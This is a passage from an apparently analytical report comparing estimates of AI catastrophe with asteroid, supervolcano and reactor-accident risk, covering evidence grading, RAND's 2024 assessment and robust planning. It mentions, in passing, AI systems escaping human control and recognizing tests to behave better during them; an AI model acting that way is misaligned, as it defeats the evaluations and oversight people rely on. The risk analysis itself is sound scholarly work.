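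| Responsiveness to new information | Low on average, though one newly found object could change it suddenly | Probably high for the pace of AI, lower for the remaining disagreement |

The AI entry in the last row is mixed because the evidence conflicts. By 2030 people should know whether AI has progressed slowly or rapidly, and the expert panel's estimates differed fivefold between those two cases. But the participants in the adversarial collaboration expected most of their disagreement to remain in 2030. By waiting, we may therefore learn a lot about how fast AI is advancing but much less about whether people can control it.

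Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people can use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security officials three imaginary decisions, including whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. They varied the stated chance that the hostages were there (60% or 75%) and the descriptions of the evidence, the disagreement and the value of further study. Each of these three descriptions influenced how the officials judged the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online could tell the three apart when making political forecasts. This suggests that people could use a table with three grades, although a short survey can't show that it would improve real decisions.

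Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that reliability makes no difference to a simple bet, but they think it matters ethically in its own right when a policy would harm people, much as courts exclude hearsay even when it would convince a jury. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about restrictions on AI.

### Grading the methods

Another approach is to grade the method that produced a number. Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox did this in a 2020 review of the ways researchers estimate how likely existential hazards are. They assessed methods ranging from individual opinion to formal models for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for policy and communication. They found no single best method, but they said that people who study existential risk often repeat numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones are available.

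Baum replied the same year in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. He went through the ten methods again and found that the easier ones generally produce worse results. Asking someone for a number takes a minute, while building a good model of how a disaster might unfold can take years. He also argued that some decisions don't need a probability, so analysts should start from the decision and work out what information it requires. For example, if a measure is cheap and useful under any plausible estimate, a better estimate wouldn't change the decision.

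These standards could lower the grade of an AI estimate or an asteroid estimate. An asteroid estimate might combine a sound telescope survey with a casual guess about whether humanity would survive an impact. A careful breakdown of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe can be better work than that guess, even if its inputs are weaker than the telescope data.

### Requiring more confidence when more is at stake

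A grade for evidence is of little use to a government unless it affects what the government decides. The economist and philosopher Brian Hill has proposed that the more important a decision is, the more confidence a belief should require before anyone relies on it (summarized in Global Network for Advanced Management, 2017). A hunch is good enough for choosing a restaurant, but not for setting environmental policy.

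Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, turns this into a decision rule. A person has several nested ranges of probability instead of a single credal set. The narrowest range reflects everything the person is inclined to believe, including hunches, while the wider ones reflect only beliefs held with more confidence. The person uses a narrow range for a minor decision, but for a major one they use a wide range and choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. More cautious people widen the range faster as the stakes rise. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, connects this approach to Keynes's weight of evidence and the IPCC's use of confidence.

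Comparing AI with asteroids is a hard test for the rule, because AI has the larger estimated risk but the weaker evidence. If governments used the rule to ignore the AI estimate because nobody holds it with much confidence, they would also have to ignore a claim that the risk is only 0.01%, which is no better supported.

Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 10,000 units, and a safeguard costing 5 units would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. These illustrative ranges show how the choice changes:

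| Confidence required | Range for AI risk per century | Highest expected loss without safeguard | Highest expected loss with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% to 0.4% | 40 | 41 |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | 100 | 95 |
| High | 0.01% to 10% | 1,000 | 905 |

Someone who requires medium or high confidence would buy the safeguard because they can no longer rule out a higher risk, while someone who relies on hunches would not. Under this rule, weak evidence is a reason to do more when a decision concerns extinction.

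Even at a high confidence level, the chance that an asteroid over 1 km wide will hit Earth this century is at most about 1 in 120,000, so the expected loss is at most 0.083 units. A safeguard that cost 5 units and removed a tenth of that loss would not be worth buying at any confidence level.

The rule can also favour doing nothing about AI. If the safeguard might raise the risk by a tenth instead of lowering it, the highest expected loss with the safeguard becomes 1,105 units in the bottom row, compared with 1,000 units without it. Advocates of strong AI policies therefore need good evidence about both the policy and the danger.

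A more troubling consequence of Hill's rule is that a danger may attract more money because nobody has studied it. If two dangers have the same best estimate, the unstudied one gets the wider range. Someone could also invent a threat and point out that no evidence limits its probability. The rule needs a way to keep far-fetched possibilities out of the widest range, and deciding which possibilities are far-fetched is again a judgement about probability.

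### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment of both kinds of threat, covering AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe climate change and pandemics. The law defines existential risk more narrowly than Ord does. In the text quoted by the think tank AEI, the term covers only outcomes that would result in human extinction. A global catastrophic risk is one that could significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide.

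RAND did the work, and Willis and colleagues published the result in 2024. They gave estimates where they thought the evidence allowed, but declined to make probability the main basis for comparison.

The first reason Willis and colleagues gave was a lack of evidence. AI has no precedent, supereruptions are rare and the last one was long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. The team thought even careful methods of questioning experts would probably be inadequate for such new or poorly understood risks.

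Their second reason was that the threats arise from very different processes, with different kinds of evidence for each. Comparing them mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". So for every threat they asked how it could unfold, what it would do, how people could intervene and how good the evidence is. This approach directly rejects Ord's single column of numbers but keeps the threats in one table.

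| Threat | What the study gives for likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An impact by a 3 km object about every 10 million years (1 in 100,000 per century) | A geological record of impacts, plus observations of asteroids and comets |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years (0.67% per century) | Clear for the fact that they happen and their regional effects, weaker for their timing and global effects |
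| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for an increase in natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered diseases |
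| AI | No figure, "deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

The figures in the middle column concern events, not human extinction. Willis and colleagues graded each step from an event to its final outcome separately, as high, medium or low confidence. They had high confidence that humanity could recover from a disaster short of a catastrophe, and that extinction would be permanent. They had medium confidence in what is known about recovery from a catastrophe. They had low confidence in the other steps, including how an event might lead to the collapse of civilization or to extinction.

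These grades apply to all six threats, so the paths to extinction from an asteroid impact and from an AI disaster get the same low grade. Willis and colleagues expect that an object about 10 km wide would cause human extinction if nobody prepared for it well in advance, but some of the scholars whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite expect people to survive such an impact. This disagreement has little effect on the overall risk from asteroids because such impacts are rare. Whether people would survive matters much more for supereruptions, which happen often enough that a high chance of extinction from each one would make the total risk large.

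Willis and colleagues add a warning that applies to any grading system. Low confidence in an outcome means that the present understanding could easily change. It does not mean that the outcome is improbable, nor does it imply high confidence in the opposite outcome.

Their chart places threats by qualitative judgement on two scales, the quality of the evidence and the geographic extent of the damage. It often splits a threat into cases, with separate positions for small, medium and large asteroids and for the local and global effects of a supervolcano. AI appears twice, once for AI that makes existing dangers worse and once for "unaligned artificial general intelligence".

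According to the accompanying text, the strength of the evidence differs by risk. Scientists understand the natural processes behind asteroids and supervolcanoes well. Analysts can model the immediate damage from a nuclear or biological attack, but they can't reliably predict whether someone will carry one out. They can only describe scenarios in which AI threatens humanity.

Separating local threats from global ones helps with planning. Small asteroids and the local effects of an eruption are fairly well understood, and a country could prepare for them with existing methods such as evacuation. Global threats require new methods and more international cooperation.

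### Where the AI chapter goes beyond its evidence

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as amplifying other dangers. Unlike an asteroid or a bomb, it has no physical force, but it could help a terrorist design a pathogen or give a government a false warning of a nuclear attack. They also discuss AI systems taking power from humanity, and call the likelihood of this over a period such as 100 years "unknowable".

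They cite surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates for an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction were 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. They treat these numbers as a sign of what people in the field think and as a reason for more research. They don't use them to rank the risk from AI above or below the risk from asteroids.

Yet the chapter also judges likelihood. It says there is "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over within 30 years, and too little evidence to suggest that AI's effects on other dangers would lead to a global catastrophe in the period studied. Both statements may fairly describe the evidence in 2024, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the risk is low, which is the mistake the chapter warns against elsewhere. Thirty years is also much shorter than the century Ord's estimate covers.

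The forecast for the coming decade has a similar problem. A summary table lists the risk from AI as increasing, but the text says that uncertainty makes any change difficult to determine with confidence. Willis and colleagues could avoid giving a percentage, but they still needed some view of what is becoming more likely in order to describe a trend.

Evidence about AI has also changed since then. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, concerned specific systems that people can test. A grade for the AI evidence needs a date, and probably needs revising more often than a grade for the supervolcano evidence.

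The study is more persuasive on what governments could do. For AI, it lists safer design, human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release and the ability to withdraw a faulty system. It finds no credible way to prevent a supereruption, which leaves warning, evacuation and recovery. It says recovery plans don't apply to AI because nobody knows what the disaster would look like. That goes too far, since stores of food and backup power would help after several of the AI disasters the chapter describes.

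### Planning without agreed probabilities

Willis and colleagues recommend robust strategies for threats under deep uncertainty. They use a definition from a 2003 book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, in which deep uncertainty means that analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. AI plausibly meets all three conditions, while asteroid impacts meet few of them, although the effects of a very large impact on society are also deeply uncertain.

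Lempert, who co-wrote the 2024 assessment, developed robust decision making with colleagues at RAND. The method starts with some plans and looks for the futures in which they fail, whereas a conventional analysis predicts the future first and then finds the best plan for it.

Suppose a government has money for one of three plans that cost the same. It can improve sky surveys and volcano monitoring, fund AI testing and oversight, or build up food stocks and backup power. Planners work out how each plan would perform in three scenarios, though a real study might use thousands of computer-generated ones. The first number in each cell is the damage a plan prevents, in made-up units. The number in brackets is its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best of the three original plans in that scenario.

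| Plan | Eruption or impact darkens the sky | AI-assisted attack cuts off power | AI system escapes human control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky surveys and volcano monitoring | 60 (0) | 0 (50) | 0 (80) | 80 |
| AI testing and oversight | 0 (60) | 50 (0) | 80 (0) | 60 |
| Food stocks and backup power | 50 (10) | 40 (10) | 10 (70) | 70 |
| Revised plan | 40 (20) | 45 (5) | 60 (20) | 20 |

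The planners next look for cases where each plan fails. AI oversight does nothing about a darkened sky, and food stocks do little about an AI system that has escaped control. The planners therefore revise their options and test them again. The plan in the last row splits the money between the two. It prevents more than half as much damage as either plan alone because the first part of the spending on each achieves the most.

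The revised plan is not the best in any column, but it is never far behind. If the planners accept a regret of 25 or less, the revised plan is acceptable in all three scenarios, while no original plan is acceptable in more than two. Choosing a plan because it is good enough across a wide range of scenarios is called robust satisficing. In practice, planners would also decide in advance what evidence should make them change course, such as a new test result showing that AI systems can evade oversight.

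In *Tough enough?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask why anyone should follow this rule and settle for a "good enough" plan instead of looking for the best one and counting robustness among its merits. They consider support for the rule from decision theory and voting theory. The voting analogy treats each scenario as a voter who approves of any plan that does well enough in it. A plan that does well enough in many scenarios may be a better choice than one that does very well in a few and disastrously in the rest. There is also a practical reason to satisfice. The plan that comes out best in a calculation may do so because of a small, uncertain difference in the assumptions, whereas a plan with a comfortable margin can survive some mistakes.

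But the result depends on how much regret counts as acceptable. If the threshold were 15 instead of 25, the revised plan would be acceptable in only one scenario, and AI oversight and food stocks would each be acceptable in two. Counting acceptable scenarios also ignores how badly a plan fails in the others, which is a serious weakness when one of the failures could be extinction. Planners can reduce this problem by setting a separate limit on the worst outcomes, as long as some plan can meet it.

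### Do the scenarios bring probabilities back?

Critics object that a list of scenarios contains hidden probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection seriously because robust satisficing would lose much of its point if it worked only by treating every scenario as equally likely.

In the example, AI oversight and food stocks are each acceptable in two of the three scenarios at a limit of 25. If the planners divide the first column into an eruption, an asteroid and a comet, food stocks are acceptable in four of the five scenarios and AI oversight in only two. If they instead divide the last column into three ways that an AI system might escape control, the scores reverse. Writing more scenarios about a threat therefore has the same effect as raising its probability, even though nothing about the world has changed.

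Planners can sometimes compare plans without counting scenarios. At a limit of 25, the revised plan is acceptable wherever any other plan is, and in at least one more scenario, so it stays ahead however the columns are divided. When no plan has such an advantage, planners can work out how likely a scenario must be to change the decision. If they leave out the attack on the power supply, AI oversight prevents more expected damage than the revised plan when an AI system is more than twice as likely to escape control as the sky is to darken. With the supereruption rate of 0.67% per century used as the chance of a darkened sky, the chance of an AI system escaping control would have to exceed about 1.3% per century.

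This reintroduces a probability, but requires much less than a precise estimate. People who put the chance of losing control at 5% and those who put it at 20% can agree that it is above 1.3%. Those who put it at 0.1% would disagree with both, and the planners would then know which disagreement matters. They would also know that, if the higher estimates are right, the robust plan prevents less damage than AI oversight would.

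The objection is hardest to answer when planners decide which scenarios to leave out. They can't test a plan against every imaginable disaster, so they need some idea of what is plausible. Someone who accepted the RAND chapter's view of AI takeover might drop the third scenario from a 30-year plan. Food stocks would then be the better choice by maximum regret, with 10 against 20 for the revised plan. Dropping the scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so the omission needs at least as much justification as an explicit estimate.

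## A precedent: reactor accidents charted beside earthquakes and meteors

Nuclear engineers also have to decide which possible disasters to leave out of an analysis. In the early 1970s, a team of about 60 people led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out to identify every important way an American power reactor could fail badly and estimate the chance of each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. Its summary put calculated reactor accidents on the same kind of chart as earthquakes, hurricanes and meteors, and drew much the same complaint as Ord's table does now. These accidents would be far smaller than a global catastrophe, but the case is useful because we can compare the calculations with decades of later experience.

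### Working out the odds of an accident nobody had seen

The team was mainly interested in core melts, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, possibly releasing large amounts of radioactivity. American commercial reactors of the types they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). With a likelihood of 0.1, the method used earlier for human survival rules out only rates above about 1 in 87 per reactor-year, so the team needed a model to support a lower figure.

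They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The engineer adds the probabilities of rare faults if any one of them would cause the failure, and multiplies the probabilities of independent faults if they must all happen together. For example, three independent faults with a chance of 1 in 100 each have a 1 in a million chance of happening together. The team could therefore use failure records for individual parts to estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if it had never failed before.

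Adding up the paths gave a core-melt probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors the team expected by about 1980, that is 1 in 200 a year, or about 39% per century. Most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. To estimate deaths, the team ran 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They put the chance that any of the 100 reactors would quickly kill 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million a year, or 1 in 10,000 per century. They gave the same probability for a meteor killing 1,000 or more Americans.

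### What the summary showed and left out

The summary also compared an individual's yearly chance of dying from various causes, including these:

| Cause of death | Individual chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Hurricanes | 1 in 2,500,000 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

By these figures, lightning is 2,500 times as dangerous as nuclear power, though the lightning figure came from counting deaths and the reactor figure from the model.

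According to notes under the charts, the true probability of the reactor accidents might be anywhere from a fifth of the charted value to five times it. For the largest natural and human-made disasters on record, it could be as low as a twentieth of the charted value or as high as five times it. The team therefore expressed more confidence in its estimates for reactor accidents of a kind nobody had seen than in those for the worst recorded disasters.

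The charts of deaths also left out a large part of the harm, because they covered only people who would die soon after an accident. The team explained that they had no comparable figures for the long-term effects of other disasters. Elsewhere in the summary, they estimated that an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor-year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Twenty years at that rate would mean 3,400 cancers. The worst accident in the study, which was a thousand times less likely, would kill 3,300 people quickly.

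The comparison had a political purpose. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the regulator's historian, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to replace an alarming 1957 study. That study estimated that a hypothetical worst accident would kill 3,400 people, but did not calculate its probability. Commissioner James Ramey saw the new project's value for public relations and added a section comparing nuclear risks with familiar ones. This section became the summary.

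### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the use of event trees and fault trees. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure the error ranges were "greatly understated". They thought a factor of five was too small and declined to offer a replacement.

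Lewis and colleagues found mistakes that could make the risk estimate too low or too high. A fire or an earthquake can disable several safety systems at once, so treating the failures as independent makes the estimate too low. But the team had mostly not accounted for people improvising in an emergency, which makes it too high. Workers improvised during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and Lewis and colleagues credited them with saving the reactor.

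Lewis and colleagues' harshest criticism concerned a calculation for three neighbouring control rods, which help shut a reactor down. A single rod fails to work about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred disables all three, the chance is 1 in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two extremes, which is 1 in a billion. The ordinary mean is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this choice "boggles the mind". People who combine AI forecasts disagree about the same choice of average. The practical error was probably much smaller than 500 times, because an estimate based on an actual fault found in a German reactor put the chance of a failed shutdown only four or five times above the study's figure.

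Lewis and colleagues did not object to subjective probabilities as such. They pointed out that racetrack odds are only opinions, yet match the results remarkably well over time. In the reactor study, engineers had supplied judgements for particular steps, often about kinds of equipment they knew well, rather than simply guessing the overall chance of a core melt. The panel wanted the team to label these judgements clearly, and to take extra care where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of the steel vessel that holds the core.

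The panel disliked the summary's "soothing tone" and its comparisons with risks such as drowning and air travel. Several earlier reviewers had asked the team to mark correctly where each comparison curve changed from recorded events to extrapolation, but the team had not done so.

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stated that it did not regard the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. It told its staff not to compare the study's results with other risks unless they showed the wide uncertainty and mentioned how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience can support. The staff could still use the method to compare designs and find which accidents mattered most.

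### Three Mile Island and the later record

About two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, after a small loss of coolant that the operators made worse. Regulators had concentrated on large, sudden failures, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. Months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were paying too little attention to that finding.

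According to Wellock, the accident helped restore the study's reputation, and regulators began to apply its findings. The study's draft estimate of the chance of a core melt, 1 in 17,000, had also surprised the people who commissioned it, many of whom had assumed the chance was one in a million. The summary reassured the public even though the analysis behind it should have worried the engineers.

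We can now check the 1 in 20,000 against a much longer record. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four core-melt accidents in the world's power reactors up to the end of 2011. It treats the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one accident because the same tsunami struck them all. Four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years is one in about 3,700, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. The observed rate is more than five times the study's figure of 1 in 20,000.

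The last column of this table shows how surprising the record would be if 1 in 20,000 were the true rate.

| Record to the end of 2011 | Core melts | Reactor-years | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 3,731 | 17% |
| World | 4 | 14,766 | 0.7% |

The American record is compatible with the study, but the world record is not, unless the world's reactors were more dangerous than the American ones. They may well have been, since Rasmussen's team analysed only two American reactors in detail, and the world total includes Chernobyl, which had a very different design. But the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, fits the world record well, giving about a 50% chance of four or more accidents.

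The answer also depends on what counts as an accident, so reactors have a reference-class problem too, even with thousands of reactor-years of data. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts any event that damaged a reactor core. It finds ten in about 19,000 reactor-years up to the end of 2021, or one per 1,900 reactor-years, but argues that the present risk is much lower. After Fukushima, critics made similar comparisons to discredit the industry's models. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that George Apostolakis, one of the regulator's commissioners, was concerned that these comparisons were too simple.

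Apostolakis had worked on a compromise decades earlier. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) treated the study's core-melt figure as one expert's opinion, allowed for the critics' doubts about it, and used Bayes' theorem to combine it with reactors' operating record. A Bayesian would treat any figure in Ord's table the same way, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record to combine with the estimate.

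In reply to the Lewis panel, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's average figure was probably 12 times too high and could not be too low by as much as a factor of four. The world's record of reactor accidents suggests otherwise. The *Comparison* did agree with the panel that the study's error range was too narrow, and put the factor at 13.

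None of this tests the charts directly, because they showed deaths, and the number of people a core melt kills also depends on whether the containment building holds, where the wind blows and how fast people leave. As with asteroids and supervolcanoes, a good count of events shows only how often they happen.

### What carries over to AI

Critics of AI estimates could cite this case as an example of experts giving a speculative number too much authority, and people worried about AI could cite it as an example of experts underestimating a new technology's danger. Both descriptions are fair, but neither shows whether today's AI estimates are too high or too low.

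One reason is that the reactor figures were tiny and the AI figures are large. A missed cause of failure could make a 1 in a billion estimate thousands of times too low, since even a small chance that the argument is flawed can outweigh the calculated risk. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI can be at most ten times too low, because no probability exceeds 1, but it could be thousands of times too high. Understated uncertainty made the reactor charts too reassuring, but in an AI estimate it could make people either too frightened or not frightened enough.

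The evidence for the individual probabilities is also very different. Rasmussen's team could look up how often valves stick. Carlsmith's chain for AI has far fewer steps, but all its probabilities are judgements. By the Lewis panel's standard, most of its steps are like the bursting of the steel vessel, the step with no experience behind it. Tests of existing AI systems may eventually supply something like component data, but they will be harder to interpret than valve tests because an AI system could recognize a test and behave better during it.

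The reactor study's account of which failures mattered held up best, and engineers could see from Three Mile Island that it was sound. Breaking AI risk into steps could be useful in the same way, even if nobody trusts the final percentage. It might show, for example, that most of the estimated danger depends on people deploying systems they can't reliably control. Researchers could then look for evidence on that step, as the regulator should have done with small leaks.

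Following the reviewers' request about the curves would also improve a table like Ord's. The asteroid entry could list the observed chance of an impact separately from the judgement about what an impact would do to humanity, and the AI entry would have no observed part. The table would then give readers much of the information in RAND's chart of evidence while keeping the numbers.

### Whether readers notice the quality of the evidence

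Such labels help only if people take them into account, and experiments suggest that they modestly do. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a plain figure, and others saw it with a numerical range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words, so fear of losing the public's trust is a poor reason to leave out a range.

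A range describes the number but not the evidence behind it. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues tested labels for the quality of evidence in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021). In two randomized online trials, they showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of the virus. Some versions described the quality of the evidence as high, some as low, and some did not mention it.

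People who saw the "low" label trusted the information less than people who saw no label, by 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), and rated eye protection as less effective, by 0.19. Both effects are small. The "high" label made no statistically significant difference compared with no label, so people seem to have assumed that unlabelled evidence was good. If readers treat tables of catastrophic risks the same way, they will trust an unlabelled AI estimate more than they should.

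The lower rating for effectiveness suggests that labels alone can mislead. A reader who sees "low-quality evidence" beside an AI estimate may conclude that the risk itself is low, which is the mistake the RAND team warned against. The label should therefore come with a range that shows how high the risk might be as well as how low.

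## Whether the difference in evidence changes the decision

The range around an estimate matters to a government only if some values in that range would lead to a different decision. One decision to test is whether to accept a risk from AI in return for protection against asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards. The inputs to the arithmetic below come from published work, but the calculations are original to this report unless a source is named.

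### The break-even risk

The two-million-year survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that natural extinction risk is at most 1.2 in a million per year, or 0.012% per century. If AI removed all of that risk for a century, it would improve humanity's chances of survival only if it added less than 0.012% extinction risk of its own, or about 1 in 8,300. The real threshold is probably lower, because the natural risk is probably below the upper bound and AI would probably not remove all of it.

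| AI risk estimate | Probability | Multiple of break-even | Weight that reaches break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | 7 | 14% |
| All superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 32 | 3.2% |
| AI experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 250 | 0.4% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 830 | 0.12% |

The first three estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and Hadshar reports them all. Ord's estimate covers a broader outcome than extinction and is 1,000 times his own figure for natural existential risk.

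### How far the AI estimate can be discounted

The last column of the table gives the smallest weight on each estimate that would justify rejecting the trade. Suppose someone gives a weight *w* to the AI experts' 3% and the rest to the view that AI poses no extinction risk. Their overall credence is *w* × 3%, which exceeds 0.012% once *w* is above 0.4%. To accept the trade, they would have to be more than 99.6% sure that the risk is zero. If they began by giving the two views equal weight, they would need evidence favouring zero risk by about 250 to 1 to become that sure.

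A good argument that AI could not kill everyone might supply such evidence. Some tournament teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or attack supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. The first argument is a fair reason to lower the estimate, but it would bring *w* below 0.4% only if it were almost certainly right, as the cosmic-ray argument about particle colliders arguably is.

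Evidence of a very large bias in the estimates would also justify giving them little weight. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect in their Normal Tech essay that selection effects inflate the experts' figure. If these effects had inflated it tenfold, the corrected figure would be 0.3%, which is still 25 times the break-even risk. The strongest evidence for a larger error is the experiment in which the public's median was 2% when people answered in percentages but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds. Someone who gave the two answers equal weight would still have a credence of about 1%.

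The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress. This makes it harder to defend being nearly certain that both groups overestimated the danger, though it does not show that either group underestimated it.

### A weaker bound and a longer benefit

The answer can change if the natural risk is much higher. The weakest bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give is 6.9 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.7% per century. If AI removed a risk that large, the trade would be worthwhile using the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of AI risk, but not using the experts' 3%.

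At the highest rate that the evidence doesn't exclude, our species would have had only a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. A decision based on expected value should use the mean of the plausible rates instead. Someone who started by treating all rates as equally likely, then took into account our species' 200,000 years of survival, would arrive at a mean of 1 in 200,000 a year, or 0.05% per century. This is less than a seventh of the superforecasters' AI figure.

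Modern conditions could push a natural risk above these bounds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if a risk were more than twice its bound, most of it would come from modern conditions. People might then reduce it by changing those conditions, without using AI.

The case for the trade is stronger if the AI risk comes once and the protection lasts. At 0.012% per century, natural risk adds up to 0.38% after about 3,200 years, 3% after about 25,000 years and 10% after about 88,000 years. Binder (2021) argues in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that if a constant background risk never goes away, humanity will eventually die out, so even a very dangerous gamble that ends that risk is better than never gambling.

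It may still be much better to gamble later. In Binder's model, safety research reduces the AI risk while people wait, but the background risk continues. Let *m* be the background risk per year, *r* the risk from deploying the AI now, and *d* the rate at which research reduces *r*. Waiting a little longer helps as long as

*d* × *r* / (1 − *r*) > *m*

so the best time to deploy is when *r* has fallen to *m* / (*m* + *d*). If *m* is 0.1% a year and *d* is 10%, that is about 1%. With the natural bound of 1.2 in a million as *m*, it is only about 1 in 83,000. Starting from a 3% risk, research would take about 78 years to get there, and the natural extinction risk during the wait would be at most about 0.009%. The result depends on research continuing to make progress. If progress stopped at a 3% risk, waiting would no longer help.

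Binder also warns that governments and companies may accept more risk than is good for humanity, because they care more about their own survival. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would deploy AI at a risk of about 9%. Publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire if it made AI just safe enough for such a government to use.

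People could get some of this protection without superintelligent AI. Astronomers, for example, have already cut the estimated chance of a large asteroid impact this century by tracking asteroids. If people could deal with the remaining natural hazards within 500 years, only five centuries of protection would count as a benefit of AI. The break-even risk would then be 0.06%, a fiftieth of the AI experts' estimate.

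### Other benefits AI might bring

Removing human-made dangers is a stronger reason to accept an AI risk than removing natural ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their weakest upper bound on the annual natural rate.

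The superforecasters' extinction estimates for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and all natural hazards add up to about 0.09% by 2100. Even if AI removed all of that risk, their 0.38% estimate for AI would be four times too high to justify the trade. But the biorisk experts in the tournament put the extinction risk from engineered pathogens at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. With that estimate, removing the same dangers would justify an AI risk of nearly 1.1%, which is above the superforecasters' estimate for AI but below the AI experts' 3%.

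So the answer now depends on which group to trust about engineered diseases, and there is little data to settle this. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. Williams also suggests that some experts may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen. If so, that part of their estimates shouldn't count as a danger AI could remove, because AI would be creating it.

A different defence of AI concerns the people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive will eventually die of something. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that successful AI would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone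 immediately, launching it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 1,400-year figure is calculated from counted deaths among young adults, but the claim that AI could give everyone such a low death rate is a judgement. If a successful AI had only a 10% chance of doing so and otherwise left life expectancy at 40 years, the limit would be 77%. Ord's 10% estimate for AI is well below that, although it is over 800 times the limit based on natural extinction.

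The two tests differ because Bostrom's counts years of life for existing people and leaves out future generations, for whom extinction would be a far greater loss than ordinary mortality. The 97% limit also compares launching AI now with never launching it. When Bostrom allows for safety research, the best choice is often to wait some months or years before full deployment.

### Pandemics and disasters short of extinction

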